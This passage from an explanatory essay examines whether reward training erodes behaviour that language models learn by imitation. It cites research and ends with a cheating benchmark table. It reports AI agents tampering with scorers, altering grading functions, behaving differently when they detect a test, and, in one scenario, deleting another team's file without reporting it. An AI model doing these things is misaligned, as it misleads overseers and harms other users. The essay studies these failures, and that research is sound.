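An ordinary Bayesian base policy amounts to a rule against doing anything the agent knows the person would never do, while the cautious one extends that rule to anything the person might never do.

In new situations, this remedy may leave the robot with no permitted action. If every action has a minimum probability of zero across the candidates, every policy has an infinite divergence, and the robot has to ask the human courier what to do in the snow. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, so nobody has tested the remedy. The researchers mention that several separately trained models could stand in for the set of candidates, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone can show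 that the models cover all the important possibilities.

The rule would also hold back a very capable system. One reader objected online that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that people can judge results even when they can't judge methods. For instance, we would reward a cure for malaria even if no human researcher would have tried some of the steps. The paper largely concedes the point and aims for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" instead of the best possible.

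### Reward training may stay close by itself

The danger discussed so far comes from an agent that pushes as far as its budget allows, but in ordinary practice RL seems to move models less than one might expect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on language models and robots. When the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, RL preserved more of the model's existing knowledge and abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained and base policies, measured on the new task.

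Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to find one near the starting point. Suppose a robot takes the pavement 95% of the time, an alley 4% and a flower bed 1%, and new training rewards only the alley and the flower bed, equally, because they are quick. When the robot tries routes for itself, it succeeds by the alley four times as often as by the flower bed. If it learns to reproduce its successes in those proportions, it will take the alley 80% of the time and the flower bed 20%, a divergence of 3.0 from its original policy. No policy that always succeeds can be closer to the original. Fine-tuning on a demonstrator who always crosses the flower bed would solve the task equally well, but at a divergence of 4.6, because the robot has to match the demonstrator's behaviour however far it is from its own.

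*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less, and traced the difference to on-policy data rather than to other choices such as a KL penalty. Fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote before training wasn't enough to match RL, but using answers it wrote afresh for each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. This takes less compute than producing new answers at every step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the difference between RL and supervised training to the direction of the divergence. Supervised training has to spread probability over everything in the new data, which can take it away from older knowledge, whereas RL works from what the model already writes.

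This is reassuring for anyone who worries that reward training will overwrite a model's general abilities, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model, and the theorem about snow concerns bad policies whose divergence is also small. The silent teacher was fairly close to its base model by this measure too. A model could keep all its knowledge of history and chemistry and still learn to cheat on tests, if cheating was one of the high-scoring solutions closest to the base model.

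### How much of a language model comes from imitation?

Another reason for optimism is that reward training may contribute very little. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models were still mostly products of imitation, and that RLVR, despite all the attention it received, had contributed far less.

The main argument is that reward training gives a model much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, a 10,000-token text gives the model a correct answer at every token. A 10,000-token attempt at a problem produces only a verdict of pass or fail, which is at most one bit. If each token of the text contains about one bit that the model couldn't have predicted, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. A verdict provides even less information when the model nearly always fails, averaging about 0.011 bits at one success in 1,000 attempts. Byrnes estimated that if half of the computing went to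 RLVR, RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns.

Byrnes gave a second calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose a random network has one chance in $10^{100}$ of completing a task, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation contributes 322 bits and RL about 10. On this account RL is still very valuable, because it turns a tool that usually wouldn't be useful into one that is.

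A reader asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their computing on RLVR if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that RLVR makes a small change in exactly the abilities that companies want. They could get the same change more efficiently by imitating a model that already has those abilities, but the company with the best model has no better model to imitate.

As further evidence, Byrnes pointed out that the models' written reasoning was still mostly readable, if sometimes odd. RLVR mostly rewards the final answer and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so a model shaped mainly by reward might well reason in what looks like random tokens. A reader objected that people also write down new ideas in familiar words, so readable text doesn't show how much RL has changed the model's processing between tokens. Byrnes agreed that ordinary language could hide some new ways of thinking,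 but did not accept that RLVR could have transformed the model completely without making its reasoning much harder to follow.

### A few bits can matter a great deal

The estimate of 0.01% may be roughly right but of little use for judging safety. Most of the information in pretraining consists of facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. One reader pointed out that such facts have almost no bearing on whether a model is dangerous, while its goals and general ways of reasoning matter a great deal and may take very little information to specify. The reader noted that a whole RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of Python.

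The theorem about the KL penalty is a mathematical version of the same point, since the instruction to maximise reward after some event is a short addition to a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner is a more extreme case, because a couple of minus signs turn what a person wants into its opposite. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a tiny amount compared with its pretraining data.

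Byrnes accepted part of this objection but answered that pretraining teaches more than facts. A base model will readily continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If the model has tools, the same kind of prediction becomes a purposeful action, learned from how people pursue their goals. The reader still had doubts, because training might produce a ruthless agent with a few leftover human reflexes, or an enthusiastic, human-like one with some ruthless instincts that it wouldn't endorse on reflection, and we can't determine which from a percentage of information. Byrnes called this a reasonable position overall.

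The share of information that each kind of training supplies helps us predict where a model's knowledge comes from, and so what it is likely to be good at. To predict what the model will do with that knowledge, we need to know what the rewards favoured and how strongly.

### Does imitated decency wear off?

Byrnes expects abilities that come from imitation to bring human behaviour with them, including human faults. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for its erratic behaviour. By Byrnes's account, its training included no RL, and its erratic behaviour was recognisably human. Byrnes expects abilities that come from RL to bring a ruthless pursuit of high scores, because that is what the training reinforces. A language model has some abilities of each kind, and more reward training should gradually weaken the decency it learned from people.

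On this view, the RL-style cheating that has already appeared is a bad sign, because if a small contribution from RLVR causes visible trouble, a larger one should cause more. What imitation taught would be diluted most in an agent that kept learning from consequences for years, as Silver and Sutton propose, because a growing share of its behaviour would come from rewards.

The courier robot shows how this could happen even with a KL penalty. Suppose the engineers keep $\lambda$ at 1 but make the trained robot the new base policy after each round of training. Each round multiplies the odds of crossing the flowers by $e^2$, so the robot crosses in 28% of deliveries after one round, 74% after two, 96% after three and 99% after four. Four rounds have the same effect as one round at $\lambda = 0.25$. The engineers could avoid this by always measuring the penalty from the original clone, but then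 it would also limit every useful change the robot had learned since.

An optimist can answer that reward training weakens only the habits that lower the reward. Suppose the engineers add the flower penalty of 4.94 that they inferred from the courier's record. The pavement now earns 2.94 more reward than crossing the flowers, and training at $\lambda = 1$ cuts the crossings from 5% to about 0.3%. Repeated rounds would cut them further. Likewise, a language model that usually solves problems honestly will mostly be rewarded for honest solutions, provided that cheating doesn't earn more. The finding that RL tends to reach solutions close to the base model supports this, since the solutions close to a decent model are mostly decent. Engineers can also limit the damage when cheating does earn more, as Anthropic did by telling its model during training that the cheats were allowed.

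This is a good answer for tasks where engineers can tell honest success from cheating. It is much less convincing for long, open-ended work, where the reward will have gaps that nobody has noticed and a capable agent has more time to find them. Byrnes accepts that measures like Anthropic's can reduce the harm but still expects more RLVR to push models in the wrong direction. Nobody has a theory of how fast this happens. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes agreed that first principles couldn't set a limit but replied that there was now at least some data.

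### How often current agents cheat

Some of the most recent data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

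| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 earlier models tasks that they could shorten by skipping checks,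 guessing answers from nearby files or altering the grading functions, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%.

The low rates at the top of the table count against the idea that heavy reward training inevitably produces an agent that cheats whenever it can. They don't show that decent behaviour learned by imitation survived. OpenAI may have fixed rewards that used to reinforce cheating, trained its models specifically not to cheat, or done something else that outsiders can't see. A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. We also can't attribute the high rates to RL, since these models differ in size, pretraining data, amount of reward training and quality of rewards. To separate the causes, researchers would have to give copies of one base model different amounts and kinds of reward training, then run them all through the same scenarios.
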